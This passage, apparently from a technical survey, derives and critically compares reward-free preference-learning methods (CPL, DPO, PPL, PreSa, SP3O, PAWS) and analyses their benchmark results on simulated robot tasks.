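$$\sum_a \rho(a \mid s)\big[\alpha \log \pi(a \mid s) - \alpha \log \rho(a \mid s)\big] = -\alpha\, D_{KL}(\rho \,\|\, \pi).$$

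The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{KL}$ measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and it is 0 when they are equal and positive otherwise. So no policy can do better than 0, and only $\pi$ gets 0 in every state. The learned policy is therefore optimal for this reward, all optimal values are 0, and the reward equals the optimal advantage.

The guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because even an untrained network that chooses every action equally often satisfies it. It does rule out some errors. Adding a constant to all the advantages would mean the probabilities no longer add up to 1, so the learned advantages can't include the kind of arbitrary constant that led the van to circle the ring road.

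Normalisation also has the drawback, noted earlier, of assigning some regret to each of several equally good actions. The model gives a step with only one possible action a 0.75 probability of being preferred to a step with three equally good ones when $\alpha = 1$, and a 0.53 probability when $\alpha = 0.1$.

According to the convergence theorem, CPL recovers the person's optimal policy, given unlimited preferences that follow the regret model with logistic noise. Like the identifiability theorem, it requires labels for all possible segments and a model flexible enough to fit them. Training also has to find the minimum of the loss, and the learner has to use the right discount factor. Hejna and colleagues list this last requirement as a limitation because the discount factor would be hard to communicate to the people giving the preferences. The learner similarly has to assume the right temperature.

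One way to prove the theorem is to compare two segments that differ only in their last action. The terms for the earlier actions cancel, so how often people prefer one segment to the other determines the ratio of the two last actions' probabilities. Since the probabilities in a state add up to 1, these ratios determine the policy there. Working backwards from the last action extends the argument to states that can't occur at the end of a segment. The published proof instead sums over the last action. As printed, that step works only without discounting, whereas comparing ratios works with or without it.

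### Many policies with the same loss

With limited data, the labels leave much of the policy undetermined. Hejna and colleagues give an example with one state and three actions, where people compare only the first two actions and choose each half the time. The loss depends only on the ratio of the policy's probabilities for those two actions, so the policies $(0.5, 0.5, 0)$ and $(0.1, 0.1, 0.8)$ fit equally well, even though the second usually takes the third action, which nobody has evaluated.

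This problem remains even when preferences are unanimous. If everyone prefers the first action to the second, the loss keeps falling as the second action's probability approaches 0, but the policy can still choose the third action 90% of the time.

In general, each comparison constrains only one weighted sum of log-probabilities. A robot task has far more combinations of states and actions than comparisons, so many changes to the policy leave the loss the same. The loss is convex in the log-probabilities, which rules out separate valleys there, but it can have a wide flat floor. (It isn't convex in a neural network's parameters.)

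Hejna and colleagues address this by multiplying the rejected segment's score by a number $\lambda$ between 0 and 1:

$$\text{loss} = -\log \text{logistic}\Big(\sum_{\sigma^+} \gamma^t \alpha \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t) - \lambda \sum_{\sigma^-} \gamma^t \alpha \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big),$$

where $\sigma^+$ is the preferred segment and $\sigma^-$ the rejected one. They adapted this bias regulariser from earlier work by An and colleagues. Raising the log-probabilities of both segments by the same amount now lowers the loss, so the policy favours actions that appear in the data. With $\lambda = 0.5$ and $\alpha = 1$, the loss on a comparison between the first two actions is 0.88 for the policy $(0.5, 0.5, 0)$ and 1.43 for $(0.1, 0.1, 0.8)$. Without the regulariser, it is 0.69 for both.

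The convergence theorem doesn't cover CPL with the regulariser. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the formula gives each of two equally likely actions a 0.41 probability of being preferred, and these probabilities don't add up to 1. $\lambda$ is better understood as a deliberate bias towards familiar actions than as part of a model of human preferences.

Behaviour cloning adds a similar bias. Hejna and colleagues first trained the policy to imitate all the segments, good and bad, before applying the preference loss, so it started with actions found in the data. This helped in some tasks and hurt in others, and they suspect it helps when unfamiliar actions are especially harmful. They also tried adding an imitation term to the preference loss, and measuring each action's probability relative to a cloned policy. All these methods keep the policy close to the data, so they are of little use if the data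 contain no good actions.

### Direct Preference Optimization as the one-step case

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), also from 2023, is a popular method for fine-tuning language models on preferences without a separate reward model. People compare two answers to the same prompt. DPO treats the prompt as a state and each whole answer as a single action that ends the episode.

In the regret model, two answers to the same prompt are one-step segments that start from the same state $s$. No state follows an answer, so $A^*(s,a) = r(s,a) - V^*(s)$, and $V^*(s)$ cancels when the two advantages are subtracted. The preference probability is therefore a logistic function of the difference in reward, which is the preference model that DPO assumes.

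DPO also keeps the new model close to a reference model $\mu$, usually the one from which training starts. Replacing the entropy bonus with a penalty for departing from $\mu$ changes the identity to $A^*(s,a) = \alpha \log[\pi^*(a \mid s)/\mu(a \mid s)]$. The CPL loss for a preferred answer $a^+$ and a rejected answer $a^-$ is then

$$-\log \text{logistic}\Big(\alpha \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a^+ \mid s)}{\mu(a^+ \mid s)} - \alpha \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a^- \mid s)}{\mu(a^- \mid s)}\Big),$$

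which is the DPO loss. CPL with a reference policy extends it to longer segments that can start in different states. DPO's success isn't evidence for regret, though, since partial return and regret make the same predictions in the one-step case.

### What became of the scaling problem

Regret was originally difficult to use because it depends on optimal behaviour under a reward estimate that keeps changing. CPL avoids this problem because it has no reward estimate. Each update uses only the policy's probabilities for the actions in the two segments, so it takes about as much computation as behaviour cloning on the same segments, and it works for policies that take camera images as input. Long segments do need a lot of GPU memory, because the loss covers every step at once.

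Learning a policy directly solves the problem if the goal is to have a robot do one task in one environment, but not if the goal is to learn what the person values, because the method no longer estimates those values.

In the earlier example, an agent at state Y can stop or go to state X, where it can turn left or right. When a person prefers "go" to "stop", a learner that fits a reward can infer that something good lies beyond X, although gradient descent may assign the reward to the wrong turn. CPL avoids this error because it only makes "go" more likely at Y, but it learns nothing about X unless people compare actions there or the network generalises from similar states.

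### Which rewards fit a learned policy

Given a policy, it is easy to write down a reward function for which it is optimal. It is harder to know whether this is the person's reward. Cho, Ju and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-labeled Preference Learning*, prove that the rewards for which $\pi^*$ is the optimal maximum-entropy policy are exactly those of the form

$$r(s,a) = \alpha \log \pi^*(a \mid s) + \beta(s) - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\big[\beta(s')\big],$$

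where $\beta$ can be any function of the state and $s'$ is the next state. Under such a reward, $\beta(s)$ is the optimal value $V^*(s)$. Choosing a reward therefore means choosing how valuable each state is, and the policy provides no information about that.

Suppose a learned policy goes to X with probability 0.8 and turns right there with probability 0.9. Let $\alpha = 1$ and assume no discounting. The table gives two of the rewards that fit this policy.

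| Action | Probability | Reward if $\beta = 0$ everywhere | Reward if $\beta(X) = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at Y | 0.2 | −1.61 | −1.61 |
| Go at Y | 0.8 | −0.22 | −2.22 |
| Left at X | 0.1 | −2.30 | −0.30 |
| Right at X | 0.9 | −0.11 | 1.89 |

In the last column, the agent receives a penalty for going to X and a reward for turning right. In the column before it, turning right earns no reward and the penalty for going to X is almost zero. Both reward functions produce the same policy, so an engineer who reads either one as a description of the person's goals could be badly wrong.

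The ambiguity doesn't matter if the user only wants to add the learned reward to another reward in the same environment. The candidates differ by reward shaping, which leaves the optimal policies unchanged, so the combined reward has the same optimal policies whichever one the user picks. The temperature still matters, because it sets the weight of the learned reward relative to the other.

Combining rewards can fail for other reasons. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* considers people who want different things from a robot but share the same safety rules. A single reward fitted to all their choices ranks safe behaviour above unsafe behaviour if everyone cares enough about safety, but it also reflects the majority's personal goals, which can conflict with a new task. In one test, the majority wanted a simulated robot to stand still and supplied ten times as much data as the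 others. To avoid this, the paper proposes fitting a range of policies to the preferences, using CPL or a conventional method, and training a higher-level policy to choose among them to maximise the new task's reward. If all of these policies are safe, the combination should usually be safe too, without a learned reward.

A user needs to pin down the reward when the environment will change, because the term $\mathbb{E}[\beta(s')]$ depends on where actions lead. If the reward is a weighted sum of known features, the user can look for weights $w$ and state values $V$ that satisfy

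$$\alpha \log \pi(a \mid s) = \phi(s,a)^\top w + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\big[V(s')\big] - V(s),$$

where $\phi(s,a)$ contains the expected features of the transition. The unknowns appear linearly, so this is a regression, with no planning inside it. A ten-by-ten grid with four moves and six features gives 400 equations and 106 unknowns. If only one set of weights fits, the user has a reward to take to a new map. The weak point is the log-probabilities of actions that rarely appear in the data, since CPL estimates them poorly and the regression uses them as well.

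### Whose future should regret include?

Cho and colleagues object that CPL doesn't really use regret. In their view, regret should compare the optimal policy with the behaviour policy, the one that produced the segment. They define the regret of a step as

$$\text{Reg}^{\pi}(s,a) = V^*(s) - Q^{\pi}(s,a),$$

where $Q^\pi$ is the value of taking action $a$ and then following the behaviour policy $\pi$. Knox and colleagues, like CPL, have $Q^*$ in its place. The new definition charges an action for the mistakes that its agent would go on to make. It will be called behaviour regret here, to keep it apart from ordinary regret.

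The definition is meant to prevent what Cho and colleagues call likelihood mismatch. In their example, a weak policy does better from one state than from another, while the optimal policy does the reverse, so comparisons of their segments favour different states. A learner that knows which policy produced each segment can explain the disagreement. Otherwise, it attributes the disagreement to chance in the environment and can favour the wrong state.

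Their method, Policy-labeled Preference Learning (PPL), expresses behaviour regret in terms of policies alone. Suppose an agent uses $\pi$ for one choice in state $s$ and behaves optimally afterwards. Its expected value is

$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}\big[Q^*(s,a) - \alpha \log \pi(a \mid s)\big] = V^*(s) - \alpha\, D_{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s) \,\|\, \pi^*(\cdot \mid s)\big),$$

because $Q^*(s,a) = V^*(s) + \alpha \log \pi^*(a \mid s)$. One choice by $\pi$ therefore costs $\alpha$ times the divergence. Adding up the cost over all the later states that $\pi$ visits gives their main theorem:

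$$Q^*(s,a) - Q^\pi(s,a) = \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{l \ge 1} \gamma^l D_{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s_l) \,\|\, \pi^*(\cdot \mid s_l)\big)\Big].$$

Write $\alpha \bar D(\pi \| \pi^*; s,a)$ for the right-hand side. Behaviour regret is then $-\alpha \log \pi^*(a \mid s) + \alpha \bar D(\pi \| \pi^*; s,a)$, ordinary regret plus the cost of the agent's future mistakes. The PPL loss is

$$-\log \text{logistic}\Big(\sum_{\sigma^-} \text{Reg}^{\pi^-}(s_t,a_t) - \sum_{\sigma^+} \text{Reg}^{\pi^+}(s_t,a_t)\Big),$$

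where $\pi^+$ and $\pi^-$ are the policies behind the preferred and rejected segments, and the learned policy takes the place of $\pi^*$. Minimising it moves the learned policy towards the preferred segment's policy and away from the rejected one's.

Cho and colleagues also point out that $\beta$ cancels out of behaviour regret, so behaviour regret is the same for every reward that fits the policy. This is an advantage over partial return, but ordinary regret has it too.

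### The extra data and what they do

An exact calculation would run each behaviour policy onwards from every step of its segment, which requires the policies and a simulator. Cho and colleagues instead treat the rest of the recorded segment as a single sample of the future. For each step of the preferred segment, they estimate the future cost as

$$\bar D \approx \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L} \log\frac{\pi^+(a_{t+l} \mid s_{t+l})}{\pi_\theta(a_{t+l} \mid s_{t+l})},$$

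where $L$ is the number of steps to look ahead. They do the same for the rejected segment with $\pi^-$. With $L = 0$, the method is CPL.

The only extra data PPL uses are the probabilities each behaviour policy gave to the actions it took. A program can record these while it generates the segments. They are usually missing from older datasets, and a person steering a robot by hand has no such probabilities. In those cases, PPL assumes the behaviour policy took each action with probability 1.

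Under the approximation, the policy labels add a fixed number for each pair inside the logistic function, because the recorded probabilities don't depend on the learned policy. If the preferred segment's policy gave its actions high probability, the learned policy has to make them more probable to reach the same prediction. When the behaviour policies are unknown, this number is 0, leaving only an uneven weighting of the actions. The weight rises from 1 at the start of a segment to 2 after $L$ steps because later actions also count as part of earlier steps' futures.

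Some of the difference between PPL and CPL may therefore come from the weighting rather than the policy labels. Cho and colleagues found that assuming certainty reduced performance only slightly on data from a single policy but much more on data from a mixture of policies.

### Testing the objection without chance

Cho and colleagues describe likelihood mismatch as confusion between a poor policy and an unlucky environment. Y and X provide a test that involves no luck. In this test, the optimal policy is still the one from the table of rewards, which goes with probability 0.8 and turns right with probability 0.9, but some segments come from a driver who always turns left at X.

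| Comparison of "go" and "stop" at Y | Regret of "go" | Regret of "stop" | Probability of preferring "go" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regret, any driver | 0.22 | 1.61 | 0.80 |
| Behaviour regret, optimal driver | 0.22 | 1.61 | 0.80 |
| Behaviour regret, driver who turns left | 2.53 | 1.61 | 0.29 |

If people judge by behaviour regret and three-quarters of the comparisons show the bad driver, they prefer "go" only 41% of the time overall. CPL then wrongly learns to stop. So the objection can hold in a deterministic task.

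But it holds only if people judge that way. If they follow ordinary regret, they prefer "go" 80% of the time whoever is driving, and CPL learns the right probability from any mixture of drivers. CPL assumes that people judge each action by what could follow under optimal behaviour. This is more precise than Cho and colleagues' description, which is that CPL implicitly treats every trajectory as if the optimal policy had produced it. The convergence theorem doesn't require the behaviour in the data to be good.

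PPL is the method that goes wrong under ordinary regret. It assumes people will rate the bad driver's "go" lower, but they don't. PPL can fit their approval by making "go" more likely than it should be, or by making a left turn at X more likely, so that the driver's future looks better. The second adjustment trains the policy to make a mistake that nobody approved.

In deterministic tasks, behaviour regret can also give a mistake more weight the later it occurs in a segment. Suppose an agent's only mistake in a ten-step segment is at the last step, where it lowers the achievable return by 1. Without discounting or the entropy bonus, the ordinary regret is 1. If the behaviour policy was certain to make the mistake, the behaviour regret is 10, because the regret at each of the ten steps includes it. The same mistake at the first step would count once. People might dislike late mistakes more,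 but the definition assumes this without evidence.

Which assumption is better probably depends on what people see. Someone who watches two short clips has little basis for guessing what each agent would do next, and certainly doesn't know its action probabilities, but someone who has watched the same robot all afternoon may well expect it to fail again. The earlier finding that beliefs about an agent's abilities change people's preferences supports Cho and colleagues to some extent. Their own experiments don't settle the question, because they labelled the comparisons with a critic (a learned value function) from one fully trained policy, which seems closer to ordinary regret than to their definition.

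The 2026 paper *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, which shares authors with PPL, applies behaviour regret to text and adds a reference policy. Adding a given word to a text always produces the same result, so any benefit there couldn't come from separating skill from luck in the environment.

### Adding safety labels

A single preference can hide a trade-off, for example when the faster of two drives is also dangerous. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* therefore collects both preferences about performance and labels marking each segment as safe or unsafe. Its method, PreSa, combines the CPL loss with a constraint based on the safety labels, without learning a reward or cost function.

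Each segment's score is a constant times the discounted sum of $\log[\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)]$, where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a policy trained by imitation. The method treats segments with above-average scores as probably safe and those with below-average scores as probably unsafe. The constraint requires the average probability of the correct safety label to be at least $\delta$. During training, a multiplier on the constraint increases while the policy violates it and decreases once the policy satisfies it, which removes the need to choose a fixed weight for safety.

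Raising $\delta$ made the learned policies safer in the paper's tests. On one simulated drone task, raising it from 0.55 to 0.95 lowered the normalised cost from 2.21 to 0.72, where anything below 1 counts as safe, and the reward fell only from 0.60 to 0.54. But the constraint applies to how the policy scores recorded segments and doesn't directly limit the harm the policy does in new situations.

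The artificial preferences in these tests followed summed reward instead of regret. The paper justifies this on the grounds that the optimal advantage is a reshaped reward with the same optimal policy. That is true for an agent that maximises the reward over time. But CPL doesn't plan, so these labels cause the same problem for it as for acting greedily on a learned reward. The tests therefore show that the combination can work with frequent rewards, but not how well it works when people judge by regret.

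### Collecting preferences during training

CPL learns from a fixed dataset, and Hejna and colleagues left an online version to future work. PPL has an online version, which alternates between running the current policy, collecting preferences on the new segments and updating the policy. Each new segment comes from a policy that has just been run, so its policy label is already known. Cho and colleagues dropped the $\lambda$ regulariser in this version, since an overrated action soon appears in a new segment and people can reject it. They found online learning quite sensitive to which segments people compare.

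SP3O, by Assmus and colleagues, departs further from CPL. It also learns without a reward model, but it assumes that people judge a segment by its rewards plus how well the policy they are watching is likely to do afterwards. Several people compare each pair of segments. If 8 out of 10 prefer the first, the program converts this into a score difference of $\log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39$. It then makes the actions in the better segment more likely in proportion to that difference, and limits how far the policy can move before it collects new preferences. A unanimous vote would imply an infinite difference, so the scores need a cap.

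With short segments, much of the score comes from people's rough guess about the future, while with long ones SP3O has to multiply many ratios between the new and old policies' action probabilities, which makes the product noisy. Like CPL, SP3O works with random transitions and with segments that start in different states. But its preferences go out of date as the policy improves, as do the praise and criticism that COACH uses, so it needs a steady supply of human judgements.

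## Testing the methods on robot control

CPL and PPL need neither a map nor a planner, so researchers could test them on simulated robots instead of small grids. Moving to a robot changes several things. The agent may see a camera image instead of a few numbers. A task may take hundreds of steps, most of them outside the segment a person judges. The labels may come from people instead of a program, and people may not follow the regret model. A fair test of scaling should separate these changes, because handling one is weak evidence that a method can handle the others. A policy can also succeed at its task even if the method hasn't learned what the person values.

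### How the CPL experiments produced their labels

Hejna and colleagues tested CPL on six tasks from MetaWorld, a benchmark in which a simulated robot arm opens doors, presses buttons and moves objects around a table. For each task, they trained a policy until it succeeded in roughly half its attempts, added random noise to its actions and recorded 2,500 episodes. The actual success rates ranged from 16% for pressing a button to 60% for opening a drawer. The segments were 64 steps long, about a quarter of an episode.

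The researchers calculated the preferences between these segments instead of asking people. They trained another agent, the oracle, until it succeeded every time, used its value estimates to calculate each segment's regret, and marked the segment with less regret as preferred. The tests therefore assume that the preference model is correct. They can show how well CPL learns from labels that follow regret, but not whether people choose this way.

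Even with a perfect oracle, the labels were hard to calculate. The researchers tried four methods that should all give the same optimal advantages: subtracting the oracle's values directly, taking the logarithm of its action probabilities, running its policy onwards from states in the segment, and using the deterministic formula for regret. The results differed, so they chose the deterministic formula, which usually agreed best with the others. They also had to change MetaWorld because it normally hides the goal's position from the agent, so the same observation and action can have different regrets in different episodes.

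The experiments used two kinds of dataset. The dense one had 2,500 segments and a label for every possible pair, about 3.1 million labels. The sparse one had 20,000 segments and 10,000 comparisons, with each segment appearing once. At ten seconds per comparison, a person would need about 28 hours to label the sparse dataset. Ranking the dense one would take roughly 25,000 comparisons with an efficient sorting method, if the person never gave contradictory answers.

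### Success rates on the six tasks

The experiments compared CPL with three main alternatives. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) imitates all the segments first, then only the preferred ones. P-IQL fits a reward function with the partial return formula, then uses an offline reinforcement learning algorithm to find a good policy from the recorded data. PPO, an algorithm often used to fine-tune language models, also uses a learned reward but collects new experience during training. The table shows the percentage of successful attempts, with the average over the six tasks in the last column.

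| Input and labels | Method | Bin Picking | Button Press | Door Open | Drawer Open | Plate Slide | Sweep Into | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State, dense | PPO | 83.7 | 22.7 | 79.3 | 66.7 | 51.5 | 55.3 | 59.9 |
| | SFT | 66.9 | 21.6 | 63.3 | 62.6 | 41.6 | 51.9 | 51.3 |
| | P-IQL | 70.6 | 16.2 | 69.0 | 71.1 | 49.6 | 60.6 | 56.2 |
| | CPL | 80.0 | 24.5 | 80.0 | 83.6 | 61.1 | 70.4 | 66.6 |
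| Image, dense | SFT | 74.7 | 20.8 | 62.9 | 64.5 | 44.5 | 52.5 | 53.3 |
| | P-IQL | 83.7 | 22.1 | 68.0 | 76.0 | 51.2 | 67.7 | 61.5 |
| | CPL | 80.0 | 27.5 | 73.6 | 80.3 | 57.3 | 68.3 | 64.5 |
| State, sparse | PPO | 68.0 | 24.5 | 82.8 | 63.2 | 60.7 | 58.2 | 59.6 |
| | SFT | 67.0 | 21.4 | 63.6 | 63.5 | 41.9 | 50.9 | 51.4 |
| | P-IQL | 75.0 | 19.5 | 79.0 | 76.2 | 55.5 | 73.4 | 63.1 |
| | CPL | 83.2 | 29.8 | 77.9 | 79.1 | 56.4 | 81.2 | 67.9 |
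| Image, sparse | SFT | 71.5 | 22.3 | 65.2 | 67.5 | 41.3 | 55.8 | 53.9 |
| | P-IQL | 80.0 | 27.2 | 74.8 | 80.3 | 54.8 | 72.5 | 64.9 |
| | CPL | 78.5 | 31.3 | 70.2 | 79.5 | 61.0 | 72.0 | 65.4 |

CPL beat supervised fine-tuning on every task in all four settings, so it learned something from the rejected segments that it couldn't have learned by imitating the preferred ones. It also beat policies that imitated only the top 5% or 10% of episodes by true reward; those policies averaged 48% to 49%. CPL had a higher average than PPO too, even though PPO used 3.84 million extra steps of experience. Hejna and colleagues found PPO very sensitive to its hyperparameters, so a better-tuned version might have come closer.

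In the most direct test of larger observations, the agent saw 64-by-64-pixel images instead of a short list of positions, while the segments and labels stayed the same. CPL's average fell by only two or three points, so its loss function works with camera images. But its lead over P-IQL shrank from 10 points to 3 with dense labels, and from 5 points to less than 1 with sparse labels. The researchers think P-IQL benefited from training on randomly shifted copies of the images, which isn't an option with states.

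CPL had a clearer advantage in training time and network size. It took 10.2 hours to learn from images on one graphics card, compared with 16.5 hours for P-IQL, and its network had 2.1 million parameters, compared with 9.6 million. CPL learns only a policy, while P-IQL also has to learn a reward function and two kinds of value function.

CPL and P-IQL learned from the same regret labels, so comparing them does not test regret against partial return. Because the labels reflect regret, P-IQL's learned "reward" is an estimate of the optimal advantage. CPL's better results suggest that fitting a policy directly is often the easier way to use these labels.

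Some of CPL's lead with dense labels may also come from tuning. The researchers tuned every method with 10,000 comparisons and kept those settings when they increased the number of labels. With 5,000 segments, CPL improved on five of the six tasks as the researchers compared each segment more often, while P-IQL sometimes got worse. On Door Open, P-IQL's reward network fitted 10,000 comparisons almost perfectly but ended with a loss of 0.16 on 80,000. A larger reward network or longer training might have reduced CPL's lead.

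### What the scores leave out

The CPL policy in these experiments was simpler than the theory allows. It output one recommended action per state, with a fixed amount of random variation around it. The log-probability of a recorded action is then, apart from constants, minus its squared distance from the recommended action:

$$\log \pi_\theta(a \mid s) \;\rightarrow\; -\lVert \pi_\theta(s) - a \rVert^2.$$

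CPL moved the recommended actions towards those in preferred segments and away from those in rejected ones. Because the policy's actions varied by the same amount in every state, the policy implied that an error of a given size always has the same regret. For a real robot arm, a small error matters much more when the gripper is closing on a handle than when it is moving through empty space. A policy of this form can't represent that difference, so it doesn't meet the convergence theorem's condition that the model be flexible enough to fit all the preferences.

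The success rates are also somewhat optimistic. The researchers ran 25 test episodes at regular intervals during training, averaged the results over eight neighbouring tests and then over the random seeds, and reported the highest point of the averaged curve. They chose this as a compromise because supervised methods such as CPL can overfit if training continues too long, but it assumes that someone can tell when to stop. In the state experiments, each run required 100 tests, or 2,500 episodes, which would take about 42 hours on a physical robot at one minute per episode.

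### Human labels for walking and hopping

Hejna and colleagues also ran tests with real human preferences, using comparisons that the developers of an earlier method, Preference Transformer, had collected. The tasks come from the D4RL benchmark, where the simulated robots Walker and Hopper have to move forward. "Medium-Expert" data mix recordings of a mediocre policy with recordings of an expert. "Medium-Replay" data contain everything an agent did while learning to reach the mediocre level. Each Medium-Expert dataset had only 100 human comparisons, and each Medium-Replay dataset had only 500.

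That was too few for CPL alone, so the researchers first trained a model to predict the human's choice from two whole segments. They used its predictions to label many more pairs, then trained CPL on those. Preference Transformer instead fits a reward model with a transformer network and trains a policy on it with offline reinforcement learning. On the benchmark's scale, a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100.

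| Data | Human comparisons | P-IQL | Preference Transformer | CPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker-Medium-Expert | 100 | 99.9 ± 6.2 | 110.2 ± 0.8 | 109.2 ± 0.2 |
| Walker-Medium-Replay | 500 | 71.6 ± 5.9 | 76.6 ± 3.2 | 48.3 ± 3.7 |
| Hopper-Medium-Expert | 100 | 88.6 ± 3.6 | 86.7 ± 6.8 | 109.1 ± 0.7 |
| Hopper-Medium-Replay | 500 | 60.2 ± 20.6 | 78.9 ± 10.3 | 72.4 ± 3.1 |

CPL led by about 20 points on Hopper-Medium-Expert but trailed by 23 to 28 points on Walker-Medium-Replay. The researchers suggest that the Walker-Medium-Replay preferences may not follow regret closely. According to the Preference Transformer paper, one person supplied these preferences by following rules set in advance.

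This is plausible, but the contents of the datasets could also explain the result. CPL tends to stay close to recorded actions, and it reached expert level only where the recordings included an expert. The replay data contain mostly weaker behaviour, so to do well a learner has to combine good fragments from different attempts. P-IQL and Preference Transformer can do this through their value functions, which trace rewards across many steps, but CPL has no such mechanism.

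Two experiments could distinguish between these explanations. The first would train an oracle for Walker and check whether regret or partial return better predicts the 500 human choices, as Knox and colleagues did for the delivery game. The second would replace the human labels with the oracle's regret labels and train CPL again on the same segments. If CPL's score rose to the level of the others, the human labels were probably responsible, but if it stayed near 48, the problem would be in the data or CPL.

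### Adding data from weaker policies

The first CPL experiments drew all of a task's recordings from one policy. Cho and colleagues tested PPL on the same six tasks with state input, using both data from a single policy with a success rate of about 50% and a mixture that added recordings from a policy with a rate of about 20%. Again, a trained oracle supplied regret labels. These are the average success rates over the six tasks:

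| Data | SFT | P-IQL | CPL | PPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One policy, dense labels | 58.4 | 62.7 | 50.9 | 68.2 |
| One policy, sparse labels | 55.4 | 68.7 | 51.1 | 71.7 |
| Two policies, dense labels | 42.7 | 52.3 | 34.1 | 57.5 |
| Two policies, sparse labels | 44.0 | 57.8 | 40.4 | 66.2 |

PPL had the highest average in every row, with about 6% of P-IQL's parameters. But it did better than P-IQL in only 14 of the 24 combinations of task and dataset, and much of its average lead came from Bin Picking. With sparse labels and two policies, for example, PPL succeeded in 83.8% of Bin Picking attempts, against 48.0% for P-IQL. Over the other five tasks, PPL averaged 62.6% and P-IQL averaged 59.8%.

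The gap between PPL and CPL is much larger, but knowing which policy produced each segment can explain only part of it. When all the data came from one policy, there were no policies to distinguish, but PPL still led by 17 points with dense labels and 21 with sparse ones. Adding data from the weaker policy increased these leads by only five or six points. Most of PPL's gain on single-policy data must come from something else, perhaps the extra weight it gives to later actions in a segment.

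It is also unclear why CPL did so much worse here than in its original tests, even falling below supervised fine-tuning on average. To check, Cho and colleagues reran CPL on the original data, where it averaged 64.0% with dense labels and 61.9% with sparse ones, fairly close to the published 66.6% and 67.9%. Most of the shortfall came from Plate Slide and, with sparse labels, one highly variable result on Bin Picking. PPL averaged 65.0% and 63.1% on the same data, so it had no clear advantage over CPL there.

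The two groups had prepared their data differently. Hejna and colleagues' code cut off each recording after the robot succeeded, so that successful moments wouldn't dominate the segments. Cho and colleagues kept the full recordings. They also skipped a step in which the oracle trained on the recorded episodes as well as its own experience, which may have made their labels noisier. On Button Press, no method exceeded 32% success in the original experiments, but every method reached at least 49% with the new data. On Bin Picking, CPL's success rate with dense labels fell from 76% in the rerun to 23% with the new data.

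The training settings may have differed too. Cho and colleagues write that they changed only the dataset, but they list a dropout rate of 0.25 for the rerun of CPL and no dropout for the new experiments. Dropout randomly switches off parts of a network during training to limit overfitting, and Hejna and colleagues had found that it helped every method. A useful follow-up would rerun CPL on the new data with dropout, and then again with the recordings cut off after success.

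On Door Open, PPL collected the highest total reward of any method but had a fairly low success rate. Cho and colleagues attribute this to an imprecisely designed reward function, which a policy can exploit without opening the door properly. Since the oracle's regret labels derive from the same reward function, a learner could match the preferences well and still have a low success rate.

In another test, PPL collected its own data during training. It used 9% as many parameters as PEBBLE, an earlier method that fits a reward function to preferences, and the same number of preferences, and it performed about as well on average across five MetaWorld tasks. PEBBLE also had the advantage of exploring each environment before receiving any labels. However, PPL's labels were based on regret calculated using a fully trained oracle, while PEBBLE's standard software compares segments by their summed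 reward. If PEBBLE's labels were produced that way here, they lacked the information in PPL's labels about what would happen after each segment ended.

### An independent comparison with far fewer labels

*PAWS*, by another research group, tests CPL on ten MetaWorld tasks with 50 or 500 comparisons instead of thousands. For each task, the researchers took recordings in equal parts from four policies saved at different stages of one agent's training. They argue that this mix resembles real data from operators with different skills more closely than recordings from a single policy with added random noise. They labeled the comparisons using the probabilities that the best policy gave to the recorded actions.

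The paper's own method learns an advantage for each step, adds up the advantages over a segment $\sigma$ and uses the total to decide how strongly to imitate the whole segment. Each of its actions gets the same weight,

$$\exp\Big(\frac{1}{\lambda}\sum_{\sigma} \hat A(s_t,a_t)\Big),$$

where $\lambda$ controls how far the best segments dominate. (It has nothing to do with CPL's $\lambda$.) The first two columns of results below give average success rates over the ten tasks.

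| Method | 50 oracle labels | 500 oracle labels | Button Press, 50 human labels | Door Open, 50 human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 46.2 | 57.3 | 44.7 | 73.6 |
| P-IQL | 48.9 | 70.7 | 53.2 | 64.0 |
| CPL | 42.9 | 67.6 | 47.5 | 55.6 |
| Preference Transformer | 50.1 | 73.5 | 55.2 | 76.9 |
| Weighted segments (simple network) | 50.8 | 78.3 | 56.2 | 86.0 |

With 50 labels, CPL did worse on average than behaviour cloning, which ignores the labels. With 500, it was 10 points better than behaviour cloning and 3 points worse than P-IQL. It still had the best result of any method on Button Press and Drawer Open. CPL had beaten P-IQL in the original experiments, and either the number of labels or the mixture of policies could explain the reversal.

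CPL did less well on four locomotion tasks. With 500 labels, it had a slightly lower average return than behaviour cloning on three of them. On the fourth, Walker2d, its average return was 446, compared with 266 for behaviour cloning, 947 for P-IQL and about 1,000 for weighted segments.

The comparison also included a version of CPL that penalizes departures from a reference policy. *PAWS* describes this version as related to PPL. It performed almost the same as ordinary CPL, at 42.1% and 67.3%. However, it doesn't seem to use records of which policy produced each segment, so this is not an independent test of PPL.

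Ten people who had not worked on the paper each labelled 50 pairs per task, and each training run used one person's labels. CPL did slightly better than behaviour cloning on Button Press, within the margin of error, but 18 points worse on Door Open. The human and oracle columns aren't directly comparable. Behaviour cloning doesn't use labels, but its scores differed in the oracle experiment with 50 comparisons (69% on Button Press and 48% on Door Open), so the recorded segments must have been different. CPL may have done poorly with human labels because people didn't follow regret or because 50 labels were too few. It also did poorly with 50 oracle labels, so having too few labels would be enough to explain the result.

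The design of the experiment probably helped weighted imitation. If one of four policies is much better than the rest and its action probabilities determine the preferences, the preferred segments will often come from that policy, so imitating them is a good strategy. The researchers acknowledge that the method would be less suitable when a segment mixes good and bad actions, because it imitates all of them equally. They expect weights for single actions to work better when the mistakes are independent random noise, which is how Hejna and colleagues varied their data.

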